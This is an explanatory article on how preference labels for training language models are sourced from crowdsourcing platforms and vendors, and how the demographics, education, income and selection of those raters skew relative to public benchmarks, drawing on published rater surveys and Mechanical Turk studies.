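# Demographic and political skews of the crowdsourcing platforms used for preference labeling

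## How preference labels are bought, and from which platforms

Preference labeling means paying people to compare answers from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and record which is better. Companies and researchers then train models on those records. Many of the labelers came from crowdsourcing platforms, websites where people sign up to do paid jobs online. Amazon's Mechanical Turk was the best known until it closed in September 2026; Prolific and Upwork are still running. The members of these platforms are not representative of any country, and survey researchers have spent years measuring how they differ from the public in age, education, income, politics and religion. Anyone with a preference dataset can use these measurements to judge whether its labelers were unusual and whether that matters.

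### From one choice to a reward model

A preference label is a recorded judgment that one of two or more answers is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the training method that uses these labels, compares two replies to a chatbot user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One bluntly tells the user to practice the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges that the situation is stressful and suggests one quick run-through and an early night. Neither reply contains an error, and people with different ideas about comfort could choose different replies with equal justification.

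*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, collected preference labels. A worker (anyone who does paid tasks on a crowdsourcing platform) asked the model for help with a text-based task. The model gave two responses, and the worker chose the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued with a new pair of responses at each turn, so one conversation typically produced about four comparisons. In a second set of conversations, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response. The project gathered roughly 160,000 comparisons in total.

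Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, jareddk posted what looks like the matching instruction screen. The instructions, which fit on a page, are to treat the AI like a friend or an expert, choose the most helpful and honest response, check facts if possible, and click a smaller button when the two responses seem about equal. Workers could thus mark how strong their preference was, but Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight, regardless of strength.

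Under this arrangement, a rater (a worker who gives preference labels) influences the data by choosing what to ask about and then choosing between the answers. Some projects instead give raters ready-made prompts, so raters influence the data only by choosing between answers.

Preference labels can depend on who makes them. Bai and colleagues compared their workers' labels with those of Anthropic's own researchers on about 320 examples and found average agreement of about 63 percent, where random choice would give 50. They suspected that the examples were unrepresentative, and some of the disagreement must come from carelessness or near-ties, but the two groups still often preferred different answers.

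Nobody can label every answer a model might ever give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the labels. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the answer's score. The usual version, as Lambert sets it out, rests on a formula from the statistician's theory of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

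P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent probability of being chosen. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 73 percent, and a two-point gap gives it 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the answer the rater chose.

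The scores depend on who the raters are. If, in a hypothetical case, 70 of 100 raters prefer the warm reply about the presentation, the best-fitting score gap is the logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85 in favor of warmth. If a different 100 raters split evenly, the gap is zero. In practice a pair may get only one label, and the reward model has to generalize from similar pairs, but the averaging works the same way. The formula has no term for who the rater was, so it combines the labels into a single scale whatever mixture of people gave them.

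The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some newer methods train directly on the chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model, but the labels are just as influential. Bai and colleagues found that their scores predicted workers' choices well. They inferred that users would prefer the trained model at a predictable rate, but only "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". Checking that condition requires data on the people who work on the platform.

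### How workers reach the task

A dataset's rater pool is everyone whose labels it contains. These raters first joined a platform and then passed any filters for the task, and both steps can skew the pool.

Mechanical Turk was an open task market. Buyers, whom Amazon called requesters, posted small jobs called Human Intelligence Tasks, or HITs, often for a few cents each. Workers browsed the list, took jobs they qualified for, and received payment when the requester approved the result. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) writes that she joined as a worker in 2015 because an illness meant she had to work from home. She says the work was pitched at single parents, caregivers, people with disabilities and others who faced barriers to ordinary jobs. Recruiting this way will draw people who need flexible work, whatever their age or politics.

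Requesters on Mechanical Turk filtered workers by their record of approved and rejected work. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) describes an experiment in which workers wrote example sentences for testing language software. Its pre-test was open only to workers in the United States with an approval rate of at least 98 percent and more than 1,000 approved HITs. Of the 155 people who took it, 145 wanted more such work. The researchers excluded 24 of them after reading their answers, and 99 of the remaining 121 took part. For preference labeling, Bai and colleagues recruited in a similar way. They invited US workers who held Amazon's "Master" qualification, then judged the most productive of them by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were. Workers who had joined Mechanical Turk only a month before could not enter either pool, so a survey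 of all its workers is only an approximate guide to the ones who labeled a given dataset.

Prolific and CloudResearch Connect are pools of people who have joined to take part in studies. Members fill in a profile with their age, education, politics and so on. Researchers specify the profile they want, and members who fit can see the study and take a place. This makes it easy to order a quota sample, in which the researcher fills places until the sample matches the population on chosen traits, such as age and sex. The accuracy of the match depends on the accuracy of the profiles.

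Upwork is a site where clients post jobs and choose individual freelancers from those who apply. Bai and colleagues also hired there, and found it easier to encourage very careful work where they could pay by the hour. Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid by the task, were much faster and produced about 80 percent of the data. People who produce more labels have more weight in a dataset, which favors the faster platform's workers and the fastest individuals.

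Lucid belongs to a fourth type, the survey exchange, which buys access to respondents from many sources, such as survey panels and reward sites, and routes them to whichever survey has room. A respondent may have signed up only with a rewards program. Exchanges are used more for survey research than for model training, but they often supply the large comparison samples in studies of Mechanical Turk and its rivals.

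The largest buyers have moved away from posting tasks themselves. AI laboratories now tend to rely on specialized vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Lambert writes that the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then organizes the workforce and delivers labels in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a smaller contract of around $500,000. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of later ones. Some teams buy no human labels and use another language model to make the comparisons, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He also lists as open questions who provides the labels and how a lack of diversity among labelers would show up in the model.

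### Opt-in and probability samples

All of these routes yield opt-in samples, in which people sign themselves up and nobody knows what chance any given member of the public had of being included. For a probability sample, researchers draw names or addresses at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, then try to recruit the people they drew. They know the chance of selection for everyone on the list, so they can generalize to people they never interviewed. Survey methodologists have begun to apply the same thinking to labeling. The slides of *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a course in survey methods, compare missing annotators to the classic problem of a list that misses part of the population, and the choice of which annotators to employ to the choice of whom to sample.

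Measuring a platform's skew requires a benchmark, which is the corresponding figure for the general public. If 60 percent of a platform's workers had a college degree and the benchmark were 35 percent, the skew would be 25 percentage points. Benchmarks for age, education and income come from the US Census Bureau and its large household surveys. The Bureau does not ask about party or religion, so researchers get those benchmarks from the American National Election Studies, which has interviewed Americans around presidential elections since 1948, and the General Social Survey, which the research organization NORC has run since 1972. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, supplies other benchmarks from its panel of randomly recruited adults.

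Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* is the best single demonstration that the type of sample matters. In June and July 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to six online samples of about 5,000 US adults each, 29,937 people in total. Three samples came from panels that recruit by mailing invitations to randomly drawn home addresses. The other three were opt-in samples, one from an exchange, one from a single opt-in panel, and one from a blend of the two kinds of source. Pew compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from high-quality government sources on topics such as health, work, family and voting. It then averaged the absolute differences, in percentage points, between the survey figures and the official ones.

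| | Probability panels | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all adults, 28 benchmarks | 2.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Range across the three samples | 2.3 to 3.0 | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| Average error, ages 18 to 29, 25 benchmarks | 3.6 points | 11.2 points |
| Average error, Hispanic adults, 25 benchmarks | 3.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Benchmarks missed by more than 5 points | 2 to 5 of 28 | 11 to 17 of 28 |

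The errors in the opt-in samples remained after the standard corrections, which is uncomfortable for buyers of labels. All three opt-in samples had quotas for age by gender, for race and ethnicity, and for education. Pew Research Center also weighted all six samples by the same procedure, counting some respondents more heavily to bring each sample's makeup closer to the population's. Getting the right number of young people into a sample does not help much if those who join are unlike other young people, or if they answer at random. Pew attributes much of the error to the second problem, "bogus respondents" who mostly click "yes" whatever the question.

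The figures do not apply directly to a rater pool. Pew did not name the vendors, and its samples were the kind pollsters buy, not groups of workers who had passed a writing test. A pre-test should screen out many careless workers. But buyers who recruit by approval record usually set no quotas and apply no weights, so the pool's makeup is uncorrected. The errors could be smaller or larger than 5.8 points, and the only way to find out is to measure them on the platforms themselves.

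Random recruitment doesn't guarantee a representative sample either, because researchers know the chance that an address receives an invitation but not the chance that the person living there accepts. All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within one point. People who agree to join a panel are more politically engaged than average, even after weighting. If a platform differs from a survey benchmark on politics by a few points, part of that gap may therefore come from error in the benchmark.

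### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on July 30, 2026. On August 25, it announced that it would shut the service altogether (PYMNTS, *Amazon Sunsets Crowd-Sourced Work Platform MTurk*, 2026). Annie Palmer reported the news for CNBC the same day (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*). The service closed permanently on September 30, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Amazon gave no reason beyond an "assessment" of its services. Krista Pawloski, an organizer with the workers' group Turkopticon, told CNBC that the platform had been in decline for years and that many workers had already moved to competitors.

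Mechanical Turk's workers still matter after its closure because their labels are still available. Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, most of which came from Mechanical Turk, are free to download, and a model trained on them next year will learn from choices that people made in 2022 or earlier. Some datasets may also contain Mechanical Turk labels credited to another service. Until the closure, customers could order labels from its workers through two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, without posting tasks on the marketplace.

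Most survey research on crowdsourcing platforms is also about Mechanical Turk, and nobody can draw a new sample from it now that the marketplace is gone. When a dataset has no record of its raters' traits, the existing surveys are the main evidence left. The useful surveys are those from around the time of the labeling, because the platform's membership changed over its 21 years.

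## Finding out who labeled a preference dataset

Descriptions of raters are usually in an appendix to the paper that introduced the dataset, or in its card, a short document published alongside the data. Anyone who wants to know how unusual the raters were should look for these facts:

- which platform or vendor supplied the raters, and in what period
- which countries they could work from
- what record or qualification they needed before they could see the task
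- what test they had to pass, and who marked it
- what instructions they worked under
- how many raters there were, and what share of the labels each one gave
- how many raters judged each pair of answers
- whether anyone surveyed the raters about themselves, and how many answered

Four projects, two at Anthropic and two at OpenAI, disclosed enough about who labeled their data to be worth examining in detail.

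### Hiring and screening

OpenAI described its screening most fully for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Candidates first marked which texts were sensitive, meaning toxic, sexual, violent, political or otherwise likely to upset someone. They then ranked several model answers to the same prompt. The researchers did both tasks themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also answered some delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7. Candidates then named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic traits, so it used this last question to assemble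 a team that collectively covered many groups. The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement and a writing grade of 6, and made the final choice by judgment.

Screening candidates by how often they agree with researchers can greatly change who ends up in the rater pool. Suppose half the candidates would agree with the researchers on 80 percent of comparisons and the other half on 70 percent. With a test of 50 comparisons and a strict 75 percent cutoff, about 81 percent of the first group would pass and about 22 percent of the second, so an even split among candidates would become almost four to one among raters. That's a good result if the second group disagreed out of carelessness, but if they had a different idea of a good answer, the test has removed most of the people who held it. The test scores don't show which explanation is right. OpenAI's soft cutoffs would have had a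 weaker effect in the same direction.

Ouyang and colleagues partly checked whether their screening had selected people with eccentric tastes. They hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test and used them only to evaluate the finished models. The unscreened group preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the screened group did, and its members agreed with one another slightly more, 77 percent of the time compared with 73. These results suggest that the screening did not select for eccentric tastes, but the evidence is fairly weak. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the equally large GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and people who disagree about much else will still agree on a preference that strong. The two groups also came from the same vendors, so comparing them would not reveal a skew they shared.

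Bai and colleagues at Anthropic guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges of answers, so they spot-checked workers' writing instead of filtering on agreement. This leaves more room for raters whose preferences differ from the researchers', but it favors people who write fluently and have a lot to say to a chatbot. Those people probably have more education and more interest in technology than the average worker. Besides the US Masters, the researchers tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workers. They thought the quality was considerably lower, though they based this on spot-checks, not a systematic study.

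Some projects have set education and language requirements. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a suitable level of education and excellent English as normal expectations for labelers, and gives DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow as an example. A degree requirement changes not only the education of the pool but also its age, income and politics, because all three are related to education.

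Workers do some of the filtering themselves. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its red-team data, the conversations in which workers tried to provoke bad behavior. The instructions warned workers about upsetting content and encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. That was the right way to treat the workers, but people who find such material distasteful probably contributed less to a dataset about what is harmful as a result. The InstructGPT contractors labeled full-time, so anyone who wanted a few spare-time tasks a week was unlikely to be among them.

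Labeling instructions can also produce patterns that look like traits of the raters. Anthropic left "helpful" largely undefined, while OpenAI wrote detailed instructions, revised them during the project and settled edge cases with the contractors in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues therefore list their own preferences among those the model was trained to follow. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a plain answer, and they suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what the model knew. Someone who found a preference for hedging in the labels and knew only the raters' ages and nationalities might look for a cultural explanation. At OpenAI's request, the raters also put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

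### How many raters made most of the labels

A head count can misrepresent a dataset because a few people often do most of the labeling. In the early part of Anthropic's helpful and harmless project, roughly 20 workers produced about 80 percent of the data. Bai and colleagues later gave their high-priority tasks to a group of around 30 "select" workers, about half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk's "Masters". The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85 percent of the group's comparisons in a given week, because they were faster and chose to take on more work. The average Mechanical Turk worker therefore supplied between four and six times as many labels as the average Upwork worker.

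A survey of the raters can poorly describe who made the labels if some raters labeled more than others. Suppose that 9 of 15 Upwork workers and 3 of 15 Mechanical Turk workers were under 35, or 40 percent of all raters. If the Mechanical Turk workers gave 82.5 percent of the labels, and everyone on the same platform gave the same number, people under 35 would have made only 27 percent of the labels.

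A single number can summarize the concentration. If pᵢ is the share of labels that came from rater i, the effective number of raters is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …).

If 40 raters contribute equally, the effective number of raters is 40. When some contribute far more than others, it falls toward the number of people who gave most of the labels. If 20 people gave 80 percent of the labels, the effective number cannot exceed about 31, however many others gave the rest. Ganguli and colleagues report that around 50 of the 324 workers in the red-team project made about 80 percent of the attacks, so the effective number there is at most 77. The 50 surely contributed unequally too, which would make it lower still.

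Pools this small would be unrepresentative even if their members were chosen at random. A random sample of 31 Americans would typically be off by about nine percentage points on a trait that half the public has. A group that makes up a tenth of the country would have about three members in the sample, and their personal quirks would be taken as the views of the whole group. With a few dozen raters, it is therefore more useful to find out the direction and size of the skew than whether there is one.

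A large number of comparisons can still reflect the preferences of only a few people. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers turned each ranking into every pair it contained, so one person's ranking of nine answers became 36 comparisons. The training set had about 33,000 prompts and some ten times as many pairs, all from about 40 people. Most comparisons had only one labeler each because of cost, so the dataset seldom shows where a second person would have chosen differently.

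The people who write the prompts can also skew a preference dataset. Anthropic's workers wrote their own prompts, but OpenAI's raters wrote only about a fifth of those used to train the reward model. The rest came from customers who had tried earlier models on OpenAI's website. Most of those customers had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the list toward their own networks. A demographic survey of the raters would not detect this skew.

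### What the rater surveys found

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave their raters voluntary demographic surveys. OpenAI's published results for InstructGPT and Anthropic's for its red-team data describe two very different groups who did similar work at about the same time.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic red-team data |
|---|---|---|
| Raters in the pool | about 40 | 324 |
| Answered the survey | 19 | 115 |
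| Platforms | Upwork, Scale AI | Mechanical Turk (307), Upwork (17) |
| Countries | at least ten | United States only |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 26% | 0% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 47% | 25% |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 11% | 34% |
| Aged 45 or over | 16% | 39% |
| Women | 44% | 52% |
| White | 32% | 82% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 64% |

The InstructGPT percentages are less reliable than they look because only 19 labelers responded to the survey. The nationality percentages fit 18 answers: four Filipino, four Bangladeshi, three American, and one each from seven other countries. Ouyang and colleagues summarize their raters as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, which is true only if Bangladesh, a South Asian country, counts as Southeast Asian. The survey may have caused the confusion. Ten of the 19 respondents described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, but the published categories include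 no South Asian one, so the Bangladeshi respondents may have picked the closest option.

Ganguli and colleagues compared their raters with the US Census. The clearest skew was in education. The paper reports that 66 percent of raters had at least a college degree (64 percent by the counts in its table), compared with 33 percent in the Census. Race was much closer to the Census, with 79 percent of raters white according to the text and 82 percent according to the table, compared with 76 percent nationally. Only one of the 115 respondents chose "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish", although Hispanic people make up nearly a fifth of the US population. The form may explain part of this gap. The answers add up to exactly 115, which suggests that respondents could pick only one category, so anyone both white and Hispanic would have had to choose between the two. The Census asks about Hispanic origin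 separately from race.

Most of the raters in both projects did not answer. There is a simple way to see how much that could matter. If a pool has N raters, n of them answered, and k of those had some trait, the true share with the trait must lie between

k / N and (k + N − n) / N.

The lower figure assumes that none of the raters who didn't answer had the trait, and the upper figure assumes that all of them did. For the share of InstructGPT raters who were Filipino or Bangladeshi, the range is 20 to 75 percent. For red-team workers with a degree, it is 23 to 87 percent, which includes the national figure of 33 percent. But the pool could match the nation only if about 16 percent of the workers who didn't answer had degrees, compared with 64 percent of those who did. That's hard to believe, so the education skew is probably real, even if its size is uncertain. The InstructGPT survey shows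 only that the pool was international and included many young graduates, and it would be unwise to take any of its percentages literally.

Two years earlier, OpenAI had collected preference labels for a model that summarized text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the company hired and trained its own labelers and did not use Mechanical Turk. Twenty-one of them answered an optional survey. They came from a range of countries and backgrounds but were more likely to be white and American. The raters surveyed for the later project were majority Asian, so a single profile of OpenAI's raters would be wrong for at least one of these datasets.

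Neither the InstructGPT survey nor the red-team survey included results on party, ideology, religion or income, so readers have to rely on surveys of the whole platform for those traits.

Rater statistics can also cover people who made no preference labels. Bai and colleagues point out that the raters for LaMDA, a Google dialogue model of the same period, rated each answer on its own instead of comparing answers. The questions about recruitment apply equally to LaMDA's raters, even though they made a different kind of judgment.

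### What an anonymous survey cannot answer

All the surveys from these four projects were anonymous. Anonymity makes sense because people may not want their employer to have a file on their ethnicity or sexual orientation, and they may suspect that they could lose work over an answer. OpenAI told its summarization labelers that their answers would not affect hiring or firing.

Ganguli and colleagues cannot link labels to the traits of the workers who gave them. They know that 25 percent of the people who answered their survey were between 25 and 34, and they know which answer each worker chose in tens of thousands of conversations. But they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether younger workers judged harm differently from older ones. They also cannot tell whether the roughly 50 workers who made most of the attacks answered the survey, so its results could mostly describe people who contributed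 very little to the dataset.

An anonymous survey of labelers can show that the pool is skewed, but it doesn't let researchers correct the skew by weighting, the usual method. To give graduates' labels less weight, researchers would need to know which labels came from graduates, and the survey gives only the share of graduates among the people who answered it.

A project can link labels to demographics without naming anyone by giving each rater a random code, attaching it to that person's labels and survey answers, and keeping names out of the file. OpenAI's summarization project already gave each labeler a separate profile on its own website for assigning work, so the missing step was linking it to the survey. Random codes may not protect raters in very small pools, since a 60-year-old Uruguayan among 40 contractors is easy to identify. Broad categories, such as age bands and world regions,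 reduce that risk but lose some detail.

Rater codes are useful even if a dataset doesn't include the raters' traits. A reader can use them to calculate the effective number of raters, check whether a handful of people drive a result, and retrain or rescore without the most prolific raters. If the conclusions hold, they at least don't depend on a few individuals.

### Borrowed profiles

Researchers who have not surveyed their annotators sometimes report published figures for the platform instead. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), for example, used 300 Mechanical Turk workers to judge the replies of several chatbots. In response to a checklist item about annotators' basic demographics, its authors acknowledged that they had not collected any and gave figures for Mechanical Turk as a whole from a 2018 paper by Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis. According to those figures,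 75 percent of workers were in the United States and 16 percent in India, 51 percent were men, and about 40 percent were single.

None of this describes the 300 people, because the figures were seven years old and covered everyone on the platform, including workers who would never have seen the task, qualified for it or wanted it. Estimates based on such figures can be far off. Almost all of Anthropic's 324 red-team workers came from Mechanical Turk. Going by the 2018 profile, about 50 of them would have been in India, but none were, because the project admitted only people in the United States.

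The same paper gives much better information about the people behind its training data. The researchers trained their model on ratings from CANDOR, a collection of recorded video conversations whose participants rated how each conversation made them feel. CANDOR includes a demographic table for 1,456 participants, all but 34 of whom reported their age. About 63 percent were under 35, and 63 percent were white. Anyone checking the project for skew would need to examine the two groups separately, since the CANDOR participants' ratings were used to train the model and the Mechanical Turk workers only graded it.

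A survey of one project can also be mistaken for a description of a whole company. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) write that OpenAI's annotators are predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi and that these nationalities make up 50 percent of all its crowd workers, a figure they took from another paper. In the 2022 InstructGPT survey, each nationality made up 22 percent of respondents, or 44 percent together, which was eight people. Lodoen and Orchard also report that Anthropic's annotators agreed 63 percent of the time, apparently with one another, but Bai and colleagues had measured agreement between workers and Anthropic's researchers. Small changes like these are easy to make and add up as papers cite each other, so it's safer to go back to the original table and count the respondents.

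A platform profile is still a useful starting estimate if the reader adjusts it for the filters. If the project admitted only US workers, for example, the profile should be of US workers. When it is clear which way a filter skews the pool of workers but not by how much, the estimate should be a range.

### Labels from vendors and users

The surveys from 2020 and 2022 describe small teams that researchers hired and wrote to directly. Buyers who now order labels from a specialized vendor are a step further away from the raters. InstructGPT already had this problem to a small degree. Ouyang and colleagues name Scale AI as one of their two sources of contractors but don't break the 40 contractors down by source, so readers can't tell how the vendor's recruiting affected the mix. Lodoen and Orchard's 2025 descriptions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's annotators matched the 2022 surveys, which were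 several model generations old by then. The raters in those surveys may not resemble the people who labeled data for current models.

Some preference labels now come from users. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a screen on which ChatGPT shows two responses and asks the user which is better, and they presume that OpenAI uses the choice to train later reward models. If so, these raters are users who chose to answer, and they pass no writing test and have no approval record. Their demographics can't be inferred from a survey of Mechanical Turk or Upwork workers.

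A buyer who is still negotiating with a vendor can avoid most of these problems by asking about the people who will work on the contract. A profile of the vendor's whole workforce, like a profile of Mechanical Turk, may not describe them. The most useful things to get in writing are the countries and qualifications admitted, a random code for each rater, attached to every label they produce, and a short survey linked to those codes, with questions that copy the wording of the Census or another benchmark. Adding a survey after delivery is much harder because many of the raters will have moved on to other work.

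## Comparing Mechanical Turk workers with the public on age, education and income

Researchers surveyed Mechanical Turk's workers repeatedly between 2008 and 2020, and many of them compared the American workers with the American public.

### Choosing the benchmark

A researcher has to decide which population a platform's workers might represent before comparing them with a benchmark, because the choice can considerably change the measured differences.

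Hitlin (2016), in *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study*, surveyed Mechanical Turk workers for Pew Research Center. From February 9 to 25, 2016, he posted the questionnaire as a task paying between 5 cents and $2, and 3,370 workers living in the United States answered. He compared them with employed adults in the 2015 Current Population Survey, a Census Bureau household survey. College graduates made up 51 percent of the workers and 36 percent of employed adults. Only 12 percent of the workers had no more than a high school education, compared with 35 percent of employed adults. The workers also had lower household incomes, with 74 percent living in households that made $75,000 or less, compared with 47 percent of employed adults.

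Employed adults are a sensible benchmark for a report on gig work, but a developer usually wants to know how raters differ from everyone who might use the model, including people who are retired or out of work. The choice of benchmark matters a lot for age. About 1 percent of Hitlin's workers were 65 or over, compared with 6 percent of employed adults and nearly a fifth of all American adults, so the gap grows from 5 points to about 18. The choice matters less for education. The gap in the share with degrees is 15 points against employed adults and 18 points against the Census figure of 33 percent that Ganguli and colleagues used for their red-team raters.

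The income skew is smaller when workers are compared with the whole public rather than with employed adults. Every employed adult lives in a household with at least one earner, so their household incomes are higher than average. In *Demographics of People on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Moss and Litman compared workers in 2020 with the general population. Their figures put about 73 percent of workers and 60 percent of the public below $80,000, a gap of 13 points, which is about half of Hitlin's 27. The four years between the surveys may explain part of the difference. CloudResearch, which published Moss and Litman's figures on its blog, also sells access to workers and so has a reason to present them as representative. Still, 27 points is probably too high an estimate of the gap between Mechanical Turk workers and Americans as a whole.

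### Three more comparisons

Berinsky, Huber and Lenz (2012), in *Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research*, surveyed 551 American Mechanical Turk workers in February and March 2010. They admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95 percent, a filter like those in many labeling projects. The workers' average age was 32, compared with 46 for all American adults. They averaged 14.9 years of education, compared with 13.2 for the public. The researchers also examined an expensive online panel that the American National Election Studies had recruited by dialing random telephone numbers. Its members averaged 16.2 years of education before weighting, so they differed more from the public in education than the Mechanical Turk workers did.

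Some of the other differences followed from the workers' youth. About half had never married, compared with a quarter of the public, and more rented their homes. The racial differences are harder to explain by age, because young Americans are more racially diverse than older ones. Only 4 percent of the workers were Black and 7 percent Hispanic, compared with 12 and 14 percent of the public.

*Who are These People?* (Huff and Tingley, 2015) compares how 2,706 Mechanical Turk workers and 1,300 respondents to the Cooperative Congressional Election Survey, an annual survey of political attitudes, answered the same questions in fall 2012. Huff and Tingley wanted to know whether the workers were mostly unemployed or all came from a few industries and places. The largest gap across 14 occupational sectors was about 5.5 points, in "other service", which employed 16.0 percent of workers and 21.5 percent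 of the comparison sample. About 90 percent of each sample lived in urban areas. The samples also had similar levels of education, which conflicts with the other surveys. Weighting the comparison sample barely changed this result, though it should have produced a gap if people who answer online surveys about politics are also unusually well educated.

Huff and Tingley also found that Mechanical Turk had trouble recruiting older people from most racial groups. When age and race are reported separately, readers can miss how rare some combinations are. In Hitlin's survey, about 12 percent of workers were 50 or over and 6 percent were Black. If those traits were unrelated, about 0.7 percent of workers would be both, compared with roughly 3.7 percent of employed adults by the same calculation. A pool with an effective size of 30 raters would usually include nobody from this group.

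The largest survey is by Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*. They posted a 30-second survey every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017, paid 5 cents, and let each worker answer once every 30 days. They collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 workers. Sixty percent of the workers were born after 1980, compared with 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 67. The share born after 1990 was 20 percent in both groups, so the difference came from people born in the 1980s, who were then in their mid-twenties to mid-thirties. The American workers were slightly older than these figures suggest, because the figures include Indian workers, who were a little younger. The survey did not ask about education.

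In each pair of figures below, the first is for workers and the second for the benchmark. The income figures are for households.

| Survey | Year and workers | Benchmark | Age | Education | Income | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berinsky and colleagues | 2010; 551 in the US | All adults, 2008 | Mean 32 / 46 | Mean 14.9 / 13.2 years | Median $45,000 / $55,000 | 60% / 52% |
| Huff and Tingley | 2012; 2,706 in the US | 1,300 people in a political survey | Younger | Similar | – | – |
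| Hitlin | 2016; 3,370 in the US | Employed adults, 2015 | Under 50: 88% / 66% | Degree: 51% / 36% | $75,000 or less: 74% / 47% | 49% / 47% |
| Difallah and colleagues | 2015–2017; 39,461 worldwide | US population (ages 18–67 for age) | Born after 1980: 60% / 40% | – | US workers, median $47,000 / $57,000 | US workers, 55% |
| Moss and Litman | 2020; US | US population (2018 for income) | Younger | – | Over $150,000: 5% / 15% | 57% / 51% |

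### Why educated workers had low incomes

Mechanical Turk had a larger share of graduates than the public but a smaller share of well-off households, even though a degree usually brings a higher income. Age explains some of this, since graduates earn less at 27 than at 50. Family circumstances probably explain more. Ipeirotis surveyed workers in February 2010 and wrote in *Demographics of Mechanical Turk* that many Americans on the site were stay-at-home parents, unemployed or underemployed. These workers may be well educated but live in households with one salary or none.

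Low pay also discouraged people who had better options. About half of the workers Hitlin asked about pay said they earned less than $5 an hour. This should keep high earners away without necessarily attracting the very poorest, and Moss and Litman's figures fit that pattern. About 13 percent of workers had household incomes under $20,000, slightly less than the public's 15 percent, while 17 percent of workers and 30 percent of the public had $100,000 or more.

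The overall figures also combine two groups. The quarter of Hitlin's workers who earned all or most of their income on the site were poorer and less educated than those who used it for extra money. Of the first group, 32 percent had degrees and 61 percent had household incomes below $40,000, compared with 58 percent and 37 percent of the second. Even the second group was more likely to fall below $40,000 than employed adults overall, of whom 20 percent did.

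Graduates also worked fewer hours on the platform. In Hitlin's survey for Pew Research Center, 60 percent of graduates worked ten hours a week or less, compared with 42 percent of other workers. This implies that graduates made up about 42 percent of those who worked more than ten hours. If a labeling task drew mainly on these heavier users, its share of graduates could exceed that of employed adults by about 6 points instead of 15. Writing tests, by contrast, raise the share of graduates. Of the red-team raters who answered Anthropic's survey, 64 percent had degrees, more than in Hitlin's survey.

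### How the workforce changed

The biggest change in Mechanical Turk's workforce was the arrival of Indian workers. *Who are the Crowdworkers?* (Ross, Irani and colleagues, 2010) combined six surveys from March 2008 to November 2009. Indians made up 5 percent of respondents in November 2008 and 36 percent a year later. Ipeirotis surveyed 1,000 workers in February 2010 and found that 47 percent were in the United States and 34 percent in India. He attributed the change to Amazon's decision to start paying Indian workers in rupees. Amazon had previously paid cash only to workers with American bank accounts and offered everyone else gift cards.

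Between November 2008 and November 2009, the average age of all Mechanical Turk workers fell from 32.9 to 31.6, even though the average age of American workers rose from 33.6 to 35.4. The overall average fell because Indian workers, whose average age was 26 by November 2009, had become a much larger share of the workforce.

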